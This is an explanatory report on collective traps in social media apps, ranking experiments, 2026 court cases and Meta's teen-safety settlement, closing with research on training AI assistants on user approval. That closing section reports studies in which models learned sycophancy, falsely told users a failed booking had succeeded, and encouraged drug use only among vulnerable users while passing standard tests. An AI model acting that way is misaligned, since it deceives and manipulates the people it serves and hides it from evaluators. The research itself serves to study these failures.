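Someone with excellent self-control may still keep an app they dislike because their friends use it. Suppose all the students on a campus use the same app. The table shows one student's assumed gain or loss compared with everyone staying. A student who quits alone loses 20 by missing jokes and invitations, but if everyone quits together, each student gains 5. A student who kept the app after everyone else quit would gain 8, perhaps by enjoying strangers' videos without feeling pressure to post.

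| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else quits |
|---|---|---|
| This student stays | 0 | 8 |
| This student quits | −20 | 5 |

Each student is better off staying on the app whatever the others do, so they all stay and get 0, although each would get 5 if they all quit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A student who stays while the others quit gets 8, so each is tempted to break a promise to quit together, and the group needs some way to enforce it. If the app were dull without classmates, so that this payoff was −3 instead, a promise would be enough because nobody would gain by breaking it.

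A researcher who asked these students how much money they would need to quit would hear 20 from each of them and might conclude that the app was valuable. But compared with a world without the app, using it leaves each student 5 worse off, and being the only student without it would leave them 25 worse off:

price of quitting alone = value of using the app − value of being left out = −5 − (−25) = 20

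In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured these prices among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, supposing the other participants at the student's university had also received offers to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. The answers could have real consequences because the researchers would later draw a random amount and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept.

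| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Quitting when others have offers to quit | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the formula above, being left out would cost the average TikTok user about $79 over four weeks and the average Instagram user about $53. The middle row shows that students still wanted a good deal of money to quit when others might be quitting too. This suggests a prisoner's dilemma but doesn't prove one, because students could have expected many classmates to turn the offer down.

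The same team asked users who wanted the platform gone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Research at UNSW Business School goes further, concluding that people stay because being off the network is worse than being on it, not because they are addicted (Donaldson, 2026, *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*). Some of the students Bursztyn's team surveyed did name addiction, so their answers don't support such a sharp contrast.

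Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps to check whether students wanted a campus-wide shutdown simply because they disliked technology companies or misunderstood an unusual question. The average student placed a large positive value on the map apps' existence. The researchers had also told students that the shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up. Respondents thought there was about a 45% chance of reaching that threshold for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were keener on the shutdown.

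The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Judging by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the app existed. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two apps. One possible reason is that some people would welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus but would never want to abolish it. College students are also unusually dependent on what their classmates are doing, so a 50-year-old who uses Facebook for a gardening group may not feel trapped.

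Competition may not solve the problem, because people who leave one feed together may move to another. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young American TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app, both if TikTok were banned nationwide and if they alone gave it up. The share who valued Instagram more under the ban was 25 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. In a separate challenge, more than 800 University of Chicago students limited their use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day. For every 10 minutes they gave up, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, though there was no control group to show what they would have done otherwise.

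The optimists' argument makes an exception for markets that one company dominates. Whether Meta dominates its market is disputed. In November 2025 a US court rejected the government's antitrust case against it, finding that TikTok and YouTube were reasonable substitutes for its apps, and the government has appealed. If the court was right, Meta was competing with serious rivals for people's attention throughout the worst of the criticism.

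### Harm to people who are not customers

Even if users could leave together, they would have little reason to do so for the sake of strangers. One user can't improve the country's politics by staying off Facebook for a night, and people who don't use Facebook can't put pressure on it by canceling a subscription or ignoring ads.

The campus experiment is a rare measurement of what non-users lose. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay to have it disappear from their campus for four weeks, and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would pay to have Instagram disappear. On average, non-users would pay more than users. But their loss is mainly social exclusion, so these figures are of little use for estimating the size of any political harm.

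Violence is the gravest example. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking online hate speech to attacks on minorities, and evidence that reducing the supply of hateful posts can reduce hate crimes offline. The victims of these attacks may never have used the platform. If an attacker scrolled past ten ads before reaching the hateful posts, the platform earned money from all ten, and neither the attacker nor the advertisers had a financial reason to object.

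### Tests that end too soon

Sometimes users did punish bad ranking, but too slowly for a launch test of a week or two to detect. Suppose a change that favors clickbait immediately raises each user's viewing by 0.5% but makes an extra 0.05% of users quit each month. A two-week test would show a gain of nearly 0.5%. The gain would disappear after about ten months, and after two years total viewing would be 0.7% lower than without the change. To predict this loss, the company would have to detect an extra 0.025% of users quitting during the test.

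YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook's clickbait penalties, described earlier, took longer to produce a benefit. In an older case from 2012, YouTube began to rank by watch time as well as clicks, which reduced clicks at first but increased retention later.

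These cases support the optimists, because users eventually rewarded the better product and a company that waited could profit. But the evidence is mostly about clickbait and other low-quality content, which annoys the person who clicks on it. Harm to bystanders would not reduce users' activity, no matter how long a test ran.

Short tests can also underestimate the loss of engagement from safer ranking. When Facebook tested a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the three-month experiment in 2020, it fell by 20%.

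### What would safer ranking have cost?

Pressure from customers is a poor excuse for not adopting safer ranking if the change would have lost the platforms very little business. If the loss would have been large, platforms accepted a version of the alignment tax whenever they chose safer ranking, and a competitor could gain by not adopting it.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested an obvious safety measure by recruiting 742 people to install a browser extension. For about half of them, chosen at random, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Software scored each post or comment by estimating the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion, and the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of what those users would have seen, and the rest of their feeds was on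 average 73% less toxic than the control group's.

Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and ad views there fell by 27%. On Twitter, ad views fell by 6%. The researchers estimated the total lost revenue at about $440, or around 60 cents per participant over six weeks. The sum is small because ads are cheap and the extension worked only on desktop computers, but a company that lost 27% of its ad views would be in serious trouble unless it could raise its ad prices. The 27% figure is probably imprecise because the experiment was so small, and it is odd that ad views fell three times as much as time spent.

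Two other results help explain why a platform might not act alone. People whose feeds had less toxic content spent 22% more time on related sites where the extension did nothing, so a platform that reduced toxic content would lose some business to platforms that didn't. Their own posts were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Other users benefit from this, but the platform earns nothing directly from it.

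In a second experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts in future, which suggests they disliked the posts they were clicking on. Profanity had no such effect, and people found it entertaining.

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested a more drastic change with a TikTok-like platform in India that has about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the normal ranking. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts (political posts that abused or threatened India's Muslim minority) and spent 35% less time on the platform.

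Random feeds had opposite effects on heavy and light viewers of toxic content, which the average doesn't show. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it, while those who had seen the least went from about 10 toxic posts a month to 13. Random feeds also made users 18% more likely to share each toxic post they saw, which suggests that some of them were looking for such posts. Many of the heaviest viewers moved to other apps. Kalra concludes that platforms won't diversify feeds voluntarily and that rules would need to cover several platforms at once.

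A 35% loss is a poor estimate of what safer ranking costs, though, because a random feed removes cricket highlights from cricket fans along with hate speech from bigots. More selective changes have been much cheaper:

| Change | Effect on content or attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts (Kalra) | 27% fewer toxic posts seen | Time down 35% |
| Toxic posts hidden (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | Average toxicity down 73% | Facebook time down 9.2%, ad views down 27% |
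| Five less divisive rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Affective polarization down 0.027 standard deviations | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 |
| Tabloid-style videos ranked lower on YouTube (Cunningham and colleagues) | Effect on viewers unknown | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, up after three months |

Stray and colleagues think their results had settled by the end of the six months, since users typically adjust to a new ranking within about three months. If so, a platform could have kept these rankings indefinitely at little cost. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern (2026), a more diverse feed and a chronological feed both showed people less contentious content than an engagement-based one and still gave them a positive experience.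 Facebook also found no loss of activity when it stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking.

Where anyone measured both, the changes that lost companies the least business also reduced harm the least. This is roughly what one would expect if companies had already adopted the changes that were good for business. It means customers' demands alone would produce some safety, but probably not much. It also means Facebook and its rivals could have gone somewhat further without losing many users. Their managers may not have known this, since several of the best experiments came years later, or they may have been unwilling to give up even half a percent.

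### Did users get what they valued?

Defenders of the platforms can reply that there was little to punish, because users got something they wanted for free. Studies that offer people money to quit support this view. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. They estimate that American social media users as a whole lose $20.3 billion a year from poor self-control. Even if all of that loss came from one platform, it would be less than half the lowest estimate of the platform's value to its users.

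The collective trap is a bigger problem for this defense. The usual studies measure how much a person would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. In the TikTok experiment that figure was $55, but the same students would have paid an average of $24 for the app to disappear from campus, so the usual method assigned a positive value to an app that the average student wanted gone. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a representative sample of adults, so it is unclear how much of the $50 billion to $300 billion would remain if people were asked about everyone quitting together. Much of it might, especially for services that people use to find information or stay in touch with distant relatives.

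Some evidence also suggests that users get something from content that looks bad for them. In a 2026 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of the 664 participants for six weeks. Those participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and they felt lonelier. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts from another group made no difference. The researchers suspect that hostile posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding them cuts people off from what their circle is talking about.

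This surprising result is more than twice the size of the benefit that the largest experiment found from quitting Facebook, and it needs replication in a bigger sample. If it holds up, some of the time people spend on toxic posts is worth more to them than critics assume, although that would not help the people the posts attack.

Users' choices also depend on the default setting. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on Instagram posts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did so, but when the company turned it on for them, 35% left it on. The other 65% chose to bring the counts back, but about a third of users were content without them, and almost none of those people would have found the setting themselves.

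## What did courts change, and what did it cost the platforms?

Customers did little to punish the platforms, but juries and state attorneys general began punishing them in 2026. Meta lost two trials in March, and in August it agreed to limit how long teenagers can spend on Facebook and Instagram, though it can still rank their feeds for engagement.

### From leaked research to verdicts

The Wall Street Journal published Meta's leaked research on Instagram and teenage girls in September 2021. In October 2023, dozens of states sued the company, accusing it of drawing young people into excessive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The first verdicts against Meta over harm to young users came in two cases in March 2026.

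A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for negligent design and for failing to warn that their platforms could be dangerous for children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July.

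Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but the case was a "bellwether", a trial that lawyers use to estimate what similar claims are worth. Thousands of private lawsuits are pending, and if 2,000 other plaintiffs each won as much, the awards would total $12 billion.

New Mexico's case against Meta relied on consumer protection law. According to Fortune (2026), a jury in Santa Fe applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. A further order in August added $567 million, bringing the total to nearly $1 billion. New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate case about data privacy.

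A second Los Angeles trial, in a case brought by two teenagers, reached jury selection in late October, after TikTok and YouTube had settled. Meta settled on October 30, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap followed on November 2, so the case ended without a verdict. The next federal trial is due in February 2027, in litigation that includes hundreds of school districts and individuals.

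### Suing over the product instead of the posts

These cases had to get around Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. A family that sued because their daughter saw posts praising starvation would probably lose, since other users wrote the posts. The plaintiffs therefore blamed the companies' own design features, such as endless scrolling and notifications. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the states' claims about deception and harmful design to go to trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

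Platforms also rely on the First Amendment, which protects editors' choices about what to publish. Supporters of suits such as Illinois's against TikTok reply that software that only predicts what will hold each user's attention makes no editorial judgment. If courts accept this, a platform will have less protection the more it ranks posts for engagement alone.

Critics object that a feed's design can't be separated from its posts. They argue that an endless scroll of boring posts would addict no one, so the feature does harm only through content that the law protects. This objection is fairly strong when the harm comes from users comparing themselves with classmates' photos, but weaker when a notification wakes a teenager at two in the morning, whatever the post is about.

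Meta also argues that plaintiffs who use several platforms can't prove which one harmed them. Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, describes this argument in Gioino (2026), *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*. Average effects on teenagers' mental health are small in the best experiments, but they don't settle whether a platform harmed a particular plaintiff, which is what a jury has to decide. Nall says the unresolved questions about Section 230 and the First Amendment affect every AI company too.

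### What Meta agreed to

The states' trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

News reports valued the settlement at either $17 billion or $18 billion, mainly because some included a separate agreement with Texas. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments listed in the multistate agreement:

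| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed installments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Older privacy claims from the Cambridge Analytica scandal | $0.46 billion |
| **Total guaranteed** | **$12.2 billion** |
| Installments due only if rivals accept similar terms | $5.0 billion |
| **Multistate maximum** | **$17.2 billion** |
| Texas, under its own settlement | Just over $1 billion |
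| **Approximate maximum with Texas** | **$18 billion** |

Meta's own announcement puts the total at about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed, so it probably counts Texas as well.

The settlement gives users under 18 two hours a day by default across Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. Meta must also block them from midnight to 6 a.m. and mute most notifications overnight and during school. Messaging is exempt, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours. Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states, so adults will face checks too.

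The settlement does much less about ranking. Meta has to offer teenagers a chronological feed without personalized recommendations and remind them about it every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off, but the ranked feed remains the default. Few teenagers are likely to switch, judging by Meta's earlier test of an option to hide likes, which hardly anyone turned on. The states did change the default for likes, which Meta must now hide from teenagers unless a parent agrees otherwise.

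The settlement also allows endless scrolling, as Jennifer King of Stanford points out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and raw data, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. But the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the public won't see most of the data.

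### Why the deal depends on Meta's rivals

Meta owes the last $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits, night blocks and age checks, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion (probably not Snap) must also owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. States qualify for the money individually or in groups, and Meta keeps the share of any state that never qualifies.

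If the rivals come under such rules, Meta's limits tighten. The night block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. California's attorney general says the daily limit falls to one hour, but PPC Land reads the agreement more precisely, as allowing one hour on each app and no more than two in total. Under that reading, a teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, while one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. If the rivals don't join, the time limit and night block can expire after five years, although the payments continue for ten.

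Meta said it wanted its rivals included because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another" (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). If that is right, a platform that adopts these limits alone would lose users to platforms that don't. Competition would then discourage safety even if every company were willing to accept the limits as long as the others did. The students who wanted TikTok gone but wouldn't quit it alone faced much the same problem.

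Meta had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. It wants its competitors to bear the same costs, and the claim that teenagers use many apps supports its defense in court. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) describes the deal as partly an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube. But the claim fits the experiments described earlier, in which people who quit Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. And if Meta had expected a two-hour limit to attract teenagers, it would have had little reason to urge its rivals to adopt one.

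The payment clause is weaker evidence than Meta's statement. Meta may have agreed to it expecting never to pay, while the states got to announce a larger total. Gonzalez Rogers questioned in court whether the condition was likely to be met, since the other companies weren't parties to the case. Lawyers for the states and Meta replied that several states were already suing those companies or considering legislation.

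The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies dealt with a similar fear by giving the companies some protection if competitors undercut them. As Gioino explains, it reduced the payments of companies that lost market share to competitors that hadn't signed. Meta's clause instead gives the states a reason to go after its competitors.

Some evidence suggests that safety has commercial value. From November 2025, Meta ran more than 3,500 national television commercials for Instagram's Teen Accounts, which suggests it wanted parents to see the app as safe. But the campaign paused in January and resumed as jury selection began for the Oakland trial, so Meta may have been thinking at least as much about the lawsuit as about parents.

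Teenagers could also move to products the deal doesn't cover. New social media platforms can join its list of rivals if they grow large enough, but products that are mainly AI chatbots are excluded.

### TikTok's deal and the case against both

By mid-November 2026 none of the three rivals appeared to have accepted terms equivalent to Meta's. TikTok had come closest, in a September settlement with Alabama that copied some of the wording from Meta's. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the TikTok settlement's product changes "pretty weak" by comparison. TikTok pays Alabama $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company.

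Both deals therefore pay public officials for bringing in other parties. Meta pays states more if its rivals accept restrictions, and TikTok pays Alabama more if other states settle. Keller calls Meta's arrangement a "bounty" and found no precedent for it. TikTok's may be more worrying, because it gives Alabama a financial reason to encourage other states to accept terms that Keller considers weak.

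Keller also objects to making rules through settlements. The First Amendment would block many of the laws that states have proposed for children's use of social media, but a company can agree to similar restrictions in a settlement. Users, including the children affected, then get no meaningful chance to challenge those restrictions. Lawfare describes Meta's settlement as "jawboning", in which a government pressures a company into limiting speech that the government couldn't limit directly.

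The states can answer that Congress has failed to act and that a judge reviewed Meta's agreement before approving it. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers received the agreement at 6 a.m. and approved it later that day, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). She considered it an excellent way to resolve the case, though she worried about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts.

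### A small bill that came late

Meta's guaranteed installments come to about $1.17 billion a year. That is 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or roughly two days' worth. The conditional payments would raise the yearly cost to about 0.8%. Florida accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". It refused to join the settlement and is still suing.

Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement in the third quarter of 2026, or around 15% of that quarter's revenue. Besides making the payments, it will lose advertising revenue whenever a teenager reaches the daily limit, and some of those teenagers may get into the habit of using another app.

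Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, told Gioino on the day of the announcement that Meta's stock "didn't go down that much". Even the maximum payment was only about 1% of Meta's $1.46 trillion market value. Meta had also warned that damages in the trial could exceed $1.4 trillion, so investors may have feared worse. They may therefore have stayed calm because the settlement was no worse than they expected, rather than because the lawsuits had cost Meta nothing.

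Almost five years passed between the leaks and the settlement. Meta's revenue for 2022 to 2025 alone was more than $600 billion, about 50 times the guaranteed payments, although most of it was unrelated to teenagers. Meta has six months from the settlement to introduce most of the product changes. A girl who was 13 when The Wall Street Journal published the research will be 18 by then, too old for the new limits.

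A penalty deters less when it is delayed or uncertain. Suppose a harmful feature earns a company $1 billion a year, and that after five years there is a 50% chance that a court will end it and impose a penalty of $8 billion. The company earns $5 billion and expects to pay 0.5 × $8 billion = $4 billion, so it still expects to profit from the feature. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the company, and would have to be even larger if the company values money today more than money in five years.

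At least some people at Meta thought about fines in this way. On the last day of testimony before the settlement, the states' lawyers showed the jury a 2023 slide about how the company might respond to regulation. It read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The Instagram design director who co-wrote the presentation said he didn't remember writing that slide.

Later cases could move faster because plaintiffs now have Meta's internal documents and a jury verdict on negligent design. But that verdict is under appeal, and the states' settlement sets no legal precedent on whether a company is liable for designing a feed that people struggle to leave.

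## Does training an AI assistant on users' approval make it worse for them?

Social media's history is relevant to AI only if companies tune their assistants on signals like those used to rank feeds, which is the last of the skeptics' four premises. An assistant writes its replies instead of picking them from a pool, so it has no formula that counts comments and likes. But people's approval of past replies shapes how it writes new ones, and a reply that pleases someone isn't always good for them.

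### How approval enters training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to give replies that people like. Usually, people pick the better of two replies to the same request. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any reply. They then adjust the assistant until its replies score well on the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT.

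Traditionally, paid raters have compared replies by following written guidelines. Users can supply the ratings instead, usually by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ratings cost a company nothing and that training on them fits its commercial interest in satisfied users. A company can also use approval without training on it, by A/B testing several versions of an assistant and releasing the one that gets the best reactions. As with feeds, enough of these tests will optimize the product for users' reactions even if the training doesn't.

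Approval is a good guide when people can judge a reply immediately, for example by running the code it contains. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approval is a poor guide for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer people want to hear often differs from the one that would help them most. Advice to leave a job may take a year to prove good or bad. By then the rating is already in the training data, and the company rarely learns how the advice turned out.

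### How a small bias becomes a large one

Suppose that raters who compare a flattering reply with an honest one pick the flattering one 55% of the time. Developers usually assume that the chance of picking reply A over reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

To match a 55% preference, the reward model must give the flattering reply a reward about 0.2 higher, since ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2.

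Developers don't train the assistant to maximize reward alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They also penalize it for moving away from the original model, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the result is:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

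The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 30% of the original model's replies were flattering, the rest were honest, and β is 0.1. Each flattering reply gets a weight of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and each honest one a weight of 1. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.30 × 7.4 = 2.2 for flattery and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 for honesty, so flattery's share after training is 2.2/2.9, or about 76%.

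| β | Training multiplies the odds of flattery by | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

Although the raters were almost evenly split, the trained model flatters people three times out of four, because RLHF shifts the model toward whatever scores higher, and the shift grows as β gets smaller. The same effect can also benefit users. If raters had preferred honesty by 55 to 45, training at β = 0.1 would have cut flattery from 30% to about 5%.

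Real replies vary in more ways than this. For the general case, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behavior more common on a given request exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among replies that show the behavior than among replies that don't. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. If β is small, however, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

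For example, suppose that every honest reply has a reward of 0.1, while nine in ten flattering replies have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, has a reward of 0.5. The average reward for flattering replies is 0.05, so a developer who checked averages would expect training to reduce flattery. At β = 1, flattery falls slightly, from 30% to 29% of replies. At β = 0.1, it rises to 71%, and nearly all of it is the charming kind.

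The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. The mechanism therefore seems to work as the theory predicts, but on most of these questions the reward models gave the corrections a higher average reward.

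Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, because that person probably shares any misconception in it. If they are right, training on ratings from users would produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters.

### Do people's ratings really favor flattery?

The evidence from actual ratings is weaker than is usually claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues), examined three public collections of human preferences. It also checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy.

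In all three collections, preferred and rejected replies most often tied on agreeableness. Overall, preferred replies were more agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and by only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they like agreement.

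Even a small margin can matter, though, because training can magnify it. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55% in the worked example. Some of those replies will have won because they were better, so the tilt toward undeserved agreement is smaller than 59% implies. But the margin in favor of agreement reached 23.4 points in one category, where Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading system marked as invalid. In Community Alignment, the margin for such claims was −2.3 points, so those raters slightly preferred replies that challenged them.

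Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. A small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges used to train it were told to emphasize these values than when they were told to play them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

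### Training on simulated users

Experiments that train a model on approval of harmful answers mostly use simulated users, because giving real people bad advice would be unethical. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted it, so the model began telling them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to take drugs, steal or use violence, and approved of replies that supported the urge, so the model began to encourage them. The model's behavior in both settings was almost entirely acceptable at the start of training, but both changes appeared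 within a few rounds.

Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so the team reran the therapy-like conversations with a group of users of whom only 2% would. The model learned to pick out these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their drug habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose a model is trained on approval, and 98% of users approve only of good advice while the other 2%, the vulnerable users, approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice wins approval from 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it approves of and win approval from everyone. Targeting vulnerable users therefore earns a little extra reward, however few of them there are. It is also hard to detect because it barely changes the average reply. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference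 between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they acknowledge that one of their settings, in which harmful choices turn out well for the user, is unrealistic. The experiment doesn't measure how many real users would reward manipulation, but it does show that a company can't assume most users' good sense will protect the rest.

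El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over an audience instead of a single user. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of these texts. The researchers trained each model on the winning texts and, in one version of the experiment, also on the audience's comments. In the paper's best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The table gives the share of texts with each problem, before and after training on choices and comments.

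| Problem | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But most of the increases were small, and the tenth rate, for disinformation in the Llama model's posts, fell by more than a quarter. Populism is also a doubtful measure of harm, since plenty of voters want it.

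El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Only about 3 more pitches in every 1,000 contained misrepresentation after training, so dishonesty can't have been the main reason people preferred them. The harm also fell on the audience rather than the model's user. In that way the experiment is more like the political parties that changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking than an assistant that flatters its user.

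### Training on real users' hearts

Meta has tried something similar on the public, training versions of its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and say that recommender systems inspired their approach.

Users gave a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts anyway, partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with real changes in the rate of hearts. The team concluded that Meta could use the predictions, along with other checks, to decide which versions to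 release.

The team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. It also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, based on expert raters' judgments. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
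| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. Users tend not to give hearts even to appropriate refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized those refusals. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

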